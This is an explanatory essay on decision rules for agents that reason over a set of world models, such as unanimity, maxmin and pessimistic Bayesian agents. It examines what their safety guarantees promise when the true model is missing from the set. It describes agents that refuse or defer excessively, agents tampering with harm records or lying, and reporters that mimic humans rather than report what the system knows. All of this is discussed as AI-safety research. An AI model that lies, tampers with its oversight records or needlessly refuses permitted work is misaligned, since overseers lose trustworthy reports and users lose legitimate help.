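# What agents that reason with a set of models can promise when the true environment is outside the set

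## What is a model-set agent, and what does it mean for the truth to lie outside its set?

A model-set agent is a decision maker, human or artificial, that bases its choices on a set of models of the world instead of a single model or an average. A *model* is a probability distribution over what will happen, given what the agent does. The idea dates from mid-twentieth-century statistics. Economists adopted it to explain how people behave when they don't know the odds, and artificial intelligence researchers now use it to design cautious machines. For example, an engineer who doesn't know whether a pump fails once in a hundred runs or once in fifty can keep both figures and look for an action that makes sense under either.

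Most results about such agents assume that one model in the set is true. The *true environment*, or the truth for short, is the distribution that governs what happens. The set is *well specified* if it contains the truth (learning theorists call this the realizable case) and *misspecified* if it doesn't. A *conditional guarantee* holds only for environments in the set, so as stated it doesn't apply when the set is misspecified. An *unconditional guarantee* holds whatever the truth is.

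### One action and three models

Suppose an agent can keep to the *status quo*, its default option, which is worth 0. Or it can take an action that pays 4 if all goes well and costs 100 if there is an accident. With an accident probability of p, the expected gain is

4(1 − p) − 100p = 4 − 104p

which reaches zero at p = 4/104, or about 3.85 per cent. The agent holds three models that agree on everything except p. The table gives their expected gains, along with some other values of p that will matter later.

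| Accident probability | Expected gain | Place in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | model in the set |
| 1% | 2.96 | model in the set |
| 2% | 1.92 | model in the set |
| 3.85% | 0 | break-even point |
| 5% | −1.2 | a truth outside the set |
| 10% | −6.4 | a fourth model, added below |

### Three rules for acting on a set

Write M for the set of models, E_m[a] for the expected value of action a under model m, and s for the status quo. Under the **unanimity rule** the agent leaves the status quo only if

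E_m[a] > E_m[s] for every m in M.

Bewley (2002) worked out this rule in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which had circulated since 1986. He started from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. He kept the usual axioms of expected-utility theory except completeness, the requirement that a person can rank any two options. Without completeness, a person's beliefs are represented by a set of probability distributions, and the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when it has the higher expected value under all of them. This leaves many pairs of gambles unranked, so Bewley added an assumption he called inertia, which says that a person stays with the status quo unless the alternative is preferable. He acknowledged that inertia is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it.

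The **maxmin rule** tells the agent to choose the option a with the highest value of

min over m in M of E_m[a].

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, expressed the same idea in terms of losses, choosing the decision whose greatest expected loss is smallest. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, describe this as a game against a malevolent Nature who answers each choice with the worst possible state, and they object that it ignores any evidence about which states are plausible. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms under which a person behaves as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of distributions.

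Part of their motive was a puzzle posed by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, another holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mixture, and drawing a ball of the winning colour earns $100. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn can explain this preference, but a set of models can. If the models range from no red balls to all red, a bet on the second urn has a worst-case expected value of $0 for either colour, compared with $50 for the first urn.

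The **supermajority rule** relaxes unanimity. The agent leaves the status quo s for an action a if E_m[a] > E_m[s] for at least a fixed share k of the models in M, say two thirds.

In the accident example, all three rules favour the action. Its smallest expected gain over the status quo, 1.92, is its *margin*. Unanimity and maxmin agree here because the status quo has the same value under every model, but they can disagree when that value varies. For example, suppose the status quo is worth 0 under one model and 10 under another, while an action is worth 1 and 9. Maxmin favours the action because its worst case is 1, compared with 0 for the status quo. Unanimity does not favour it because it does worse than the status quo under the second model.

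Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their set from a person's preferences, and their theorem doesn't require any member of it to describe the world correctly. Wald's reading, which any discussion of misspecification presupposes, treats the members as hypotheses about how the world works, so one can ask whether the right hypothesis is among them.

### The single-model veto

Suppose the set gains a fourth model, with an accident probability of 10 per cent. The action's expected gain under that model is −6.4, which is enough for both the unanimity rule and maxmin to block it. The supermajority rule still allows the action at a threshold of two thirds, but not at 80 per cent, because the action passes under three of the four models.

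The *single-model veto* is the power of one model, however implausible, to block an action under the unanimity rule. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing 5 million in one model blocks an action that would otherwise have an expected gain of 4, because that chance reduces the expected gain by 5. The online post *Safety cases for Pessimism* gives the example of a world-model in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If every action ends badly in at least one admissible model, the agent cannot act. The post considers this a graceful failure, which is fair if the status quo is harmless.

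One way to limit the veto is to give it only to the most credible models. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that weights its models by how well they have predicted so far. It selects models in order of weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share of the total, then applies maxmin to those and ignores the rest. This resembles the supermajority rule, but depends on the models' weight rather than their number. Suppose the weights are 50 per cent on the 1 per cent model, 30 on the 2 per cent model, 15 on the 0 per cent model and 5 on the 10 per cent model. If the share is 90 per cent, the agent considers only the first three models and acts. If it is 96 per cent, the agent must also include the fourth, and it does not act.

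Requiring unanimity can make an agent refuse to act often, even when it consults only credible models. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a checking layer for software agents that act on stored memories. The agent may delete a file, for example, only if deletion is safe in every "world" that survives a plausibility filter. This is a unanimity rule that uses a yes-or-no test instead of expected values. In the paper's simulator, an agent that trusted the single most plausible world acted unsafely in 41.2 per cent of episodes. The unanimous version cut this to 2.5 per cent but declined to act in 52.8 per cent of episodes. Letting it first run simple checks, such as looking up who owns a directory, removed the refusals with almost no loss of safety. An agent that cannot run such checks must still accept either more unsafe actions or more refusals.

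### What an agent can promise

People who call an agent "safe" or "robust" may mean quite different promises. A *floor on value* is a guaranteed minimum for the agent's expected value. Maxmin is designed to provide one, and here its action is worth at least 1.92 if the truth is among the three models. *Improvement on the status quo* means that the agent's action has a higher expected value than the status quo, which can be true even when both are bad. Unanimity guarantees this whenever the set is well specified, because the truth is then one of the models under which the action comes out ahead.

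*Regret* measures how much worse the agent does than the best member of a stated comparison class. In the example, the class might be just "act" and "stay". In longer problems, it may be a list of policies or the behaviour of a human expert.

An agent that never acts shows why these guarantees need separating. Whatever the truth is, it has a floor of 0 and never does worse than the status quo, and meeting these two guarantees requires no reasoning. But if the true accident rate is 1 per cent, the agent gives up 2.96 on every occasion, and its regret grows without bound. So an unconditional floor is not impressive by itself. It has to be judged together with what the agent gains, or what regret it suffers, while keeping to it.

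### Three ways of being outside the set

**A wrong parameter.** Suppose the true accident probability is 5 per cent. The three models have the right outcomes and the right form, but the wrong accident probabilities. All three favour an action that actually loses 1.2 each time, which is 3.12 below the floor of 1.92. The agent does worse than if it had stayed where it was, so it gets no improvement and has a regret of 1.2.

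The action can still yield a gain when the true rate is outside the set. At 3 per cent, for example, it gains 0.88. A rate of 1.5 per cent is also unlisted, but it lies between two of the three listed rates, and because expected value is linear in p, its gain of 2.44 lies between the gains at those two rates. In general, any single action that does better than the status quo under every model also does better under every mixture of those models. The three listed rates therefore cover the whole range from 0 to 2 per cent, at least for a one-off choice.

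The truth can lie outside the set because the agent's models have the wrong structure. Suppose the accident comes from overheating. Its probability is 1 per cent on the first use, rises by one percentage point with each further use in a row, and drops back after a rest. The fourth use in a row has an expected value of −0.16, and a run of eight loses 0.68 per use on average. But under each of the agent's models, the best plan is to run the machine without a break.

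Adding more rates to the list does not fix this. The best plan is to run for ever if the constant rate is below 3.85 per cent, and never to start if it is above. Two uses followed by one rest would earn 4.88 every three periods, but an agent has no reason to rest under any constant-rate model. Cohen and Hutter avoid the problem by letting their models depend on the entire history of actions and observations. They say that work on safe learning agents usually assumes instead that what happens next depends only on which of finitely many states the world is in now. They point out that if the environment changes over time, having watched a mentor do something safely in a given state does not show that it is safe today.

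How much a structural error matters depends on the decision. Watson and Holmes describe a statistician who fits a normal distribution to data that follow an exponential one. The error may hardly matter for estimating the average of a large sample, but it can matter a great deal for estimating the probability that a value falls in a particular interval. For example, if waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the normal distribution with the same mean and variance gets the average right but puts about 16 per cent of its probability on negative waits, which are impossible.

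**An outcome no model contains.** The three models divide all probability between a gain of 4 and a loss of 100. Suppose the true accident rate is 1 per cent, but the action also has a one in a thousand chance of burning the building down, for a loss of 10,000. The expected value is then about −7.04. No value of p can represent the fire, because all three models give it zero probability.

Bewley calls such an event a surprise, meaning that a state occurs that was not in the decision maker's state space, either because he had not thought of it or because he had given it probability zero. Bewley does not consider it irrational to make assumptions that turn out false, unless there was good reason to doubt them. His inertia assumption also applies after a surprise, so the decision maker changes his plan only if the new plan is better under every distribution he holds for the new problem. This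 rule guides his choices after the fire but does not help him prevent it.

Akewar and Ranjan's bound on the chance of an unsafe action allows for the true world being missing from the list of candidates, as well as for the filter wrongly discarding it when it is listed. If the list omits the true world 10 per cent of the time, and the filter discards it at most 5 per cent of the time when it is listed, the chance of an unsafe action is at most 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5 per cent. A more lenient filter, which keeps more of the listed worlds, lowers only the 5 per cent, because it cannot restore a world that was never listed. In their main experiment the true world was always on the list, so the low rates of unsafe action above are results for a well-specified set.

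### Measuring how far outside

To ask how much of a promise survives a small error, one needs a measure of smallness. The *total variation distance* between two models P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event E:

d(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

The distance between the 2 per cent model and a truth of 5 per cent is 0.03 for a single use, and it can only grow as the horizon lengthens. Over ten independent uses, the chance of at least one accident is about 18 per cent under the model and 40 per cent in truth, so the distance between the ten-use distributions is at least 0.22.

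*Relative entropy* adds up the logarithms of the probability ratios, weighted by P:

R(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

With the truth at 5 per cent as P and the 2 per cent model as Q, R(P‖Q) is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.98), or about 0.016. Relative entropy depends on the order of P and Q. It is infinite if P gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under Q. With the truth at 5 per cent as P and the 0 per cent model as Q, R(P‖Q) is therefore infinite, although the total variation distance is only 0.05. With the 0 per cent model as P and the truth as Q, it is about 0.051.

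The two measures give very different results when the truth includes the fire. That truth moves only a thousandth of the probability relative to the 1 per cent model, so the total variation distance is 0.001, thirty times smaller than in the wrong-parameter case. The relative entropy is infinite, because the model gives the fire zero probability. The expected loss is almost six times as large as in the wrong-parameter case. Neither measure takes into account how much loss an outcome causes.

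### Why misspecification is the normal case

Statisticians mostly don't expect even a careful modeller to include the truth in the set. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) opens with two of them. George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong, and that a scientist should therefore worry about the errors that matter and not about mice "when there are tigers abroad." David Cox, in 1995, found it absurd to think that a few formulas could exactly describe a complex physical, biological or social system. He held that the word "model" itself implies simplification, and that the point of simplifying is to capture the important and stable features.

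On this view, even careful modeling leads to misspecification, because every model is a simplification. A policy maker who consults several climate models has a set of simplifications, and adding another model only makes the set larger. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore drop Wald's assumption that the correct model is in the set, and propose a criterion that also considers distributions outside it, subject to a penalty. They class ordinary maxmin as "misspecification neutral" because its user may know that every model is wrong but still chooses as if the set contained the correct one.

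Computation adds further errors. Watson and Holmes list several standard techniques that are misspecified by design, because they replace a distribution that is too hard to compute with a simpler one. Even a modeller who wrote down the true model might therefore act on an approximation of it.

The best reply is to make the set very large. Cohen and Hutter assume that the truth is in their agent's set, and suggest that this assumption becomes harmless if the set contains all semicomputable world-models, roughly those whose probabilities a computer program can approximate. Such a set would cover the wrong parameter, the overheating machine and probably the fire. But they also say that they cannot ensure that the agent's calculations are tractable in such a general setting, so anyone who builds a working agent has to use a smaller set. A second drawback, which faster computers would not remove,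 is that such a large set also contains a model in which taking the ferry on a Tuesday ends in ruin. Under the unanimity rule, one such model is enough to stop the agent from taking the ferry.

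## What do these agents promise when the set contains the truth?

When the set contains the true environment, guarantees about a single decision take only a line or two to prove. Guarantees are harder to prove for an agent that keeps learning, because it may discard the true model.

### One decision

Let T be the truth, and suppose T is in M. An agent that leaves the status quo under the unanimity rule has found an action with E_m[a] > E_m[s] for every m in M. T is one of those models, so

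E_T[a] > E_T[s].

The action therefore improves on the status quo by at least the margin. For maxmin, let v be the lowest expected value of the chosen option a under any model in M. Then E_m[a] ≥ v for every m in M, and since T is in M, E_T[a] ≥ v. Each proof uses the assumption that T is in M only once, to substitute T for m.

Both promises are about expected values, so they don't rule out bad luck. If the 2 per cent accident model is true, on average one use in fifty still loses 100.

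Maxmin can leave an agent worse off than the status quo. Suppose the status quo has value 1 under one model and 10 under another, while an action has value 2 under both. Maxmin picks the action because its worst case is 2 rather than 1. If the second model is true, the agent gets its guaranteed minimum of 2 but would have gotten 10 under the status quo. An agent that follows the unanimity rule keeps the status quo and gets 10, but its guaranteed minimum is only 1. A designer who wants both caution and improvement can apply maxmin to the gain over the status quo instead of the value itself. The action's gains are then 1 and −8, so the agent keeps the status quo, whose gain is 0 under both models.

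An agent that requires only a supermajority can promise neither a floor nor an improvement. With the four accident models and a threshold of two thirds, the agent acts even if the fourth model is true and the action loses 6.4 on average. The proof for unanimity doesn't apply because at least two thirds of the models may not include T. The threshold doesn't limit the size of the loss either. The agent would still act if the fourth model made an accident certain, because that is only one model in four.

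*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem using a committee whose members hold equally plausible theories, exactly one of which is correct. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the majority can overrule the one who is right. But because one member is right, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least the true probability. A cautious chair can therefore use it as an upper bound without knowing which member is right.

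### Waiting until the models agree

The simplest learning agent sees exact answers. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a standard, called KWIK, for learners that are not allowed to guess. An adversary picks a series of inputs. For each one, the learner must either predict the output to within a tolerance ε or answer "I don't know", after which it observes the output, sometimes with noise. The run fails if any prediction is inaccurate. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The standard setting assumes that the true function is in the learner's hypothesis class.

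If the class is finite and there is no noise, the learner can keep every function that fits what it has seen and predict only when all of them give the same output. When they disagree, it says "I don't know", sees the answer and deletes the functions that were wrong. Each disagreement removes at least one function, so a class of N functions allows at most N − 1 "I don't know" answers. The predictions are correct because the true function is in the class and always fits the observations, so the learner never deletes it and any unanimous prediction must agree with it. Li and colleagues want the limit on "I don't know" answers to hold even when the true function is outside the class, though they accept that predictions may then be wrong. They left adapting KWIK to that case as an open problem.

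In one example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever a certain patron, the instigator, is present without another, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict which groups of patrons will fight, without knowing who these two are. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who instead memorised the result for every possible group might have to say it 1,024 times.

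Suppose a learner has to learn a rule of the form "the alarm sounds only if switches 1, 4 and 7 are on", with n switches in total. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner, which refuses to guess, may have to answer "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2).

Noise adds to the cost. To estimate an unknown probability to within ε, the learner of Li and colleagues needs

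(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

observations. For an accident rate accurate to one percentage point, with a 1 per cent chance of failure, this comes to about 26,500. A KWIK learner also gets an observation each time it declines to predict. An agent that keeps to the status quo may never find out what the action would have done.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

When outcomes are noisy, a single observation rarely rules out a model. One accident rules out the 0 per cent model, but a long run without accidents only makes the 2 per cent model less plausible than the 1 per cent model. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore keeps all its models and adjusts their weights.

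The agent starts with a countable set of models, each with a positive prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule, and the results are the *posterior* weights. The agent consults only the heaviest models, which together must exceed a share β of the weight, so those it leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. The agent then follows the policy π, a complete plan for every possible history, with the highest value of

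min over the top models m of V_m(π),

where V_m(π) is the expected discounted reward from π if m is true. This minimum is the policy's *pessimistic value*.

An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a human or a policy known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It defers if the simulated mentor would earn more in the simulated world than the agent's own best pessimistic value plus a random positive amount. It also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is zero, meaning that for every policy it could follow, at least one of the top models gives a value of zero.

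With probability 1, the agent's policy is in the limit worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. The proofs assume that the truth is in the set of world models and that the mentor's actual policy is in the set of mentor models. If the truth has positive prior weight, every other model either loses all its weight over time or ends up making the same predictions as the truth about the course the agent is on, and the proofs rely on this. They also assume that the real rewards stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent doesn't defer forever because everything looks worthless.

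Neither result limits how long the agent may take to catch up with its mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that no regret bound is possible in environments this general, because they may contain traps, mistakes from which the agent can never recover. If one of two doors is a trap and nothing distinguishes them, any agent that has to choose may pick the trap. Cohen and Hutter cite a regret bound by Vanessa Kosoy for a narrower case, in which the next outcome depends only on the current state and the action, the agent can consult an expert mentor, and the set is finite and contains the truth.

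### Why the agent doesn't cause unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the opening of a particular valve. For the agent's whole lifetime, the theorem bounds the chance that the agent makes E happen for the first time. The agent avoids doing so, unless the mentor chooses the action, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

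Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and the constant c is the prior weight of an altered copy of it, divided by w. The copy behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens, after which every reward is zero forever. The designers don't need to know what E is, and the agent doesn't need a label for it.

1. The copy is in the set. Cohen and Hutter let the set contain every model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, and they consider only events that a program can check for within related limits. If the truth is in such a set, so is the copy, because a program can run the truth, check for E at each step and switch the rewards to zero when E occurs. This is the first use of membership. If the truth were missing, there would be no reason to expect its copy to be there.

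2. Until E happens, the copy and the truth give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore changes their weights by the same factor, and the copy's weight remains c times the truth's.

3. The truth is unlikely to lose much of its weight. Let W be its current weight, T(x) the probability it gives to the next observation x, and A(x) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the models give to x. After x, the truth's weight is W × T(x)/A(x), and the inverse of that weight is A(x)/(W × T(x)). Averaging this inverse over the observations that the truth would produce gives

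   Σ T(x) × A(x)/(W × T(x)) = Σ A(x)/W ≤ 1/W.

So the inverse weight does not rise on average. By Doob's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching K times its starting value. The truth's weight therefore has at most a 1/K chance of ever falling to w/K. This is the second place where the argument needs the truth to be in the set, because T(x) cancels only if the distribution that generates the observations is also one of the weighted models.

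4. The agent leaves out models with a combined weight below 1 − β. It therefore can't leave out the copy while the copy's weight is above 1 − β.

5. With the copy among the top models, any policy whose next action causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor.

6. The agent can therefore cause E only if the truth's weight has at some point fallen to (1 − β)/c or lower. Setting K = c × w/(1 − β) in step 3 bounds the chance of this by (1 − β)/(c × w).

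Step 3 is easy to check with numbers. Suppose the agent holds only the 1 and 2 per cent accident models, with equal weights, and the 2 per cent model is true. The inverse of that model's weight starts at 2. It falls to 1.5 after an accident and rises to about 2.0102 after a safe use. The average is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 2.0102, which equals the starting value of 2. If accidents happened in 0.5 per cent of uses, the average would be about 2.008, and the argument that the inverse weight cannot rise on average would no longer apply to the 2 per cent model.

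Bengio and colleagues prove that step 3 can't be improved in general, using two models that differ only in their first prediction. In one version of their example, the true model has a prior weight of 1 per cent and gives the first observation a probability of 1 per cent, while the other model gives it a probability of 100 per cent. If that observation occurs, the true model's weight drops to about 0.0001. It stays there because the two models make the same predictions from then on.

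### What the bound requires

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of w = 0.01 and the copy has a thousandth of that, so c = 0.001. To keep the chance of failure to 1 per cent, 1 − β must satisfy

(1 − β)/(0.001 × 0.01) ≤ 0.01,

which means that 1 − β can be at most one in ten million. The agent has to consult models that cover at least 99.99999 per cent of its posterior weight. With β at 95 per cent, the formula limits the probability of failure to 5,000, which is no limit at all.

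Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while, so that the truth gains weight before the agent takes over. If the truth's weight rises to 0.5, then 1 − β can be as large as five in a million. But this doesn't help with c, because until E happens, no observation can favour the truth over the copy, so the copy remains a thousand times lighter however long the mentor acts. In a post introducing this work, Cohen notes that more complex events require a higher β.

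The bound is also useless if w is too small. With 1 − β at one in ten million and c at 0.001, the limit on failure is 0.0001/w, which is 10 per cent for w = 0.001 and 100 per cent for w = 0.0001. At w = 0 the formula divides by zero, so no β below 1 gives a bound. The designers choose the prior weights but don't know which model is true, so to use the theorem they need a lower limit on w that they trust.

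The theorem covers only actions that bring about E immediately. Cohen points out in his post that "taking an action that will probably lead to E later" is also an event, but that event may be harder to compute than E and so fall outside the limits in step 1.

The exception for the mentor also matters, because the agent can help bring an unprecedented event within reach and a mentor who doesn't notice can then take the last step. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads pays 1 while tails pays ½. However high β is, the agent ends up picking heads more than half the time, and an observer who watches for long enough becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. With the mentor alone, that would probably never happen. If the theorem covers the event of the observer reaching 99 per cent, then for β close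 to 1 the mentor will usually make the choice that finally convinces the observer.

It is unclear how useful such a cautious agent would be. In an appendix, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent should often outperform a human, because people often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real. That is a reasonable guess, but the example above needs 99.99999 per cent pessimism. Cohen says in the post that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for an AI safety newsletter, worried in a reply to the post that a safe value of β might make the agent always defer. For any fixed β below 1, the probability of deferring approaches zero, but the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes.

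### Bounding the probability of a specified harm

Much of this difficulty comes from protecting against events that nobody has described. Bengio and colleagues ask for less. In their setting, each model gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if that probability could be too high. They leave open how to produce data about harm for the models to learn from.

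The guardrail's guarantee assumes a countable set that contains the truth with positive prior weight. The guardrail ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the truth's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm under any model the guardrail keeps.

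The proof reuses the argument from step 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's weight never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays above α. Since the models' combined weight is at most 1, the guardrail then always keeps the truth. The proof needs the truth to be in the set both to keep its weight up and for the last step, where the maximum over a list that includes the truth is at least the truth's own value.

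In the accident example, suppose the weights are again 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent for the 1, 2, 0 and 10 per cent models, and the guardrail blocks any action with an accident probability above the break-even rate of 3.85 per cent. With α = 0.1 the guardrail keeps the first three models, and the highest accident probability among them is 2 per cent, so it allows the action. With α = 0.01 it also keeps the fourth, which raises the highest probability to 10 per cent, so it blocks the action. If the fourth model is true and its prior weight was 5 per cent, a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below 0.0025, so the guardrail has to block the action.

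For a truth with a prior weight of 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, α must be below one in ten thousand. Cohen and Hutter's agent needed a cutoff a thousand times smaller under the same assumptions. The difference is the factor c, because their agent has to keep the copy, whose prior weight is a thousand times smaller than the truth's, while the guardrail only has to keep the truth. A description of the harm, when one is available, therefore allows a much larger cutoff.

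Bengio and colleagues have a second result that doesn't require anyone to choose α, but it assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two models are the same. The truth's weight then approaches 1, so from some point on it is the heaviest model. Let n be the model with the largest product of weight W and harm probability h. From that point on,

W_T × h_n ≥ W_n × h_n ≥ W_T × h_T.

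The first inequality holds because the truth is the model with the most weight, which requires it to be in the set. Dividing by W_T shows that n gives harm at least as high a probability as the truth does. The result doesn't establish when this starts to hold, and it assumes independent draws, which Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions changes what it will see next.

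One experiment tested both guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely payout rules, one of them true, so a 95 per cent guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the models' harm probabilities, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward.

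When α was large, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability more often than the theorem requires. This is only partly reassuring, because the overestimates came from the safer arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50 per cent, the estimate was usually too low. The truth was also in the set from the start, so the experiment tests how much the agent gives up by being cautious and can't show what happens when the truth is outside the set.

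### Lies, tampering and truthful reporters

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. Suppose "harm" means actual harm in one model and recorded harm in another. While the recording works properly, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change, as in step 2 of Cohen and Hutter's proof. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the first model also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block tampering before it has ever happened.

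*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a post by Cohen, applies similar reasoning to agents trained with ordinary machine learning. An adversary learns a model of the world that must fit the agent's past observations and rewards almost as well as the best model available, but otherwise gives the agent as little reward as possible. The agent then trains inside that model. Suppose every lie in the training data led to the lowest possible reward. This could be because people punish only the lies they detect, or because every lie leads to punishment. If both explanations fit the data well enough, the adversary can choose a model in which every lie leads to punishment, and the agent learns not to lie even if the other explanation is more likely. The agent can also try lies that no human has encountered, because it tries them only inside the adversary's model.

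This argument only needs the model in which every lie leads to punishment to fit well enough for the adversary to be allowed to use it, even if the model is false. The truth still matters when the agent meets a new situation, because the adversary's model may count something as a lie when it isn't, or fail to count a real lie. To keep the agent from becoming too timid, Cohen suggests making it pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether it is lying, and neutral about everything else.

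The post also discusses how to find out what an AI system knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 with the example of a guarded diamond. People watch videos and label whether the diamond is still there, and developers train a "reporter" to match the labels. The reporter may become a "direct translator", which passes on what the AI system has concluded about the diamond, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person watching the video would give. Both match the labels if the people labelled the videos correctly, but the human simulator would give the wrong answer if a clever thief fooled the person watching.

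Cohen proposes training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. This works if at least one reporter is a direct translator, even if nobody knows which one. The proof is the same as the one for unanimity. People accept that the diamond is safe only if every reporter agrees, including the translator. But the post doesn't prove that training will produce a direct translator. Even if it does, a translator can pass on only what the system has worked out, so a theft that fools the system would not set off the alarm.

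## How much of the promise survives when the truth lies close to the set?

The proofs for a single decision substitute the truth T for a model in the set. If T is only close to a model, this substitution introduces an error whose size depends on how much probability the model puts on the wrong outcomes and on the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

### The cost of a small error

Let m be a model in the set, and let δ be the total variation distance between T and m for an action a. T and m then agree on a share 1 − δ of the probability and place the remaining δ differently. The shared part contributes equally to both expected values. At worst, the rest of m's probability lies on the best outcome and the rest of T's on the worst. If R is the range of outcomes, the best value minus the worst, then

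E_T[a] ≥ E_m[a] − δR.

The agent doesn't need to know which model is close to the truth. The maxmin floor v is at most E_m[a] for every model m in the set, so if the truth lies within δ of any of them, action a is worth at least v − δR.

In the accident example R is 104, because the action either gains 4 or loses 100. If the true accident rate is 5 per cent, the nearest model is the 2 per cent one and δ is 0.03. The floor falls from 1.92 to

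1.92 − 0.03 × 104 = −1.2,

which is exactly what the action is worth. No bound that uses only δ and R can do better in general.

With more than two outcomes, the bound can overstate the possible loss. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (De Bock, 2026) works out the exact worst case for a finite set of outcomes. It moves a total probability of δ to the worst outcome, taking it from the best outcome first, then the next best, and so on. Suppose the 2 per cent model also includes a one in a thousand chance of winning 1,000. R is now 1,100, so the simple bound allows the action's value to drop by 33, from 2.916 to about −30. In the exact worst case, moving the 0.001 probability of the jackpot lowers the value by 1.1, and moving the other 0.029 from runs worth 4 lowers it by 3.016, which leaves −1.2.

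R also has to cover outcomes that no model contains. With the fire, which has a one in a thousand chance of losing 10,000, the truth is only 0.001 away from the 1 per cent model. An agent that takes R from its models gets 104 and concludes that the action is worth at least 2.86. When the fire is included, R is 10,004 and the bound is −7.04, which is again the true value. An agent therefore can't rely on the truth being close to the set unless it also knows how bad the worst outcome could be.

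### Why agreement needs a margin

If the status quo has a known value, an action with margin g improves on it by at least g − δR. The promise of improvement survives if

g > δR.

In the accident example, the margin of 1.92 allows a δ of up to 1.92/104, or about 0.0185. Adding this to the least favourable model's 2 per cent gives the break-even rate of 3.85 per cent.

The unanimity rule only requires g to be positive under every model, so it guarantees no margin for error. Suppose the agent's models have accident rates of 0, 2 and 3.8 per cent. Then g is positive under all three, but only 0.048 under the last. If the true rate is 3.9 per cent, g is −0.056 and the action makes a loss. Adding a thousand models with rates below 3.8 per cent would make the agreement look more impressive, but the smallest margin would still be 0.048.

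*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an agent plans with a learned model of the world, even an arbitrarily small error in the model can reverse the ranking of two actions. In its example, each action can win a prize c. The first wins with probability ½. The second wins with probability ½ − ε/2, but the model puts it at ½ + ε/2 and so wrongly ranks it first. Choosing the second action loses the agent only cε/2 on average. In general, an action with margin g can do worse than a status quo of known value by at most δR − g. A tiny error can therefore make the promise of improvement false, but it lowers the guaranteed minimum only slightly.

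If the agent is also unsure what the status quo is worth, it must allow for two errors, and the margin has to exceed their sum. Zhu and colleagues show that both errors must be counted. Suppose one option is actually worth 2 and the other 0, but the model values both at 1. Each value is off by 1, and an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2.

The two errors can cancel when both options depend on the same event and the agent can't influence it. Suppose the status quo yields 9 in sunshine and −12 in rain, while the action yields 10 and −10. Each option varies by at least 20 with the weather, but the action is better by 1 in sunshine and by 2 in rain, so no mistake about the chance of rain can reverse the comparison.

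A large distance can also be harmless. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, the model is always wrong about a feature of the next state that has no effect on reward, such as the colour of a light. The distance is then 1, the largest possible, yet the model gives every policy its correct value. So g > δR is sufficient but not necessary, and an agent that requires it will reject some good actions. The condition is at least as strict as adding every distribution within δ of a model to the set and requiring an action to be acceptable under all of them.

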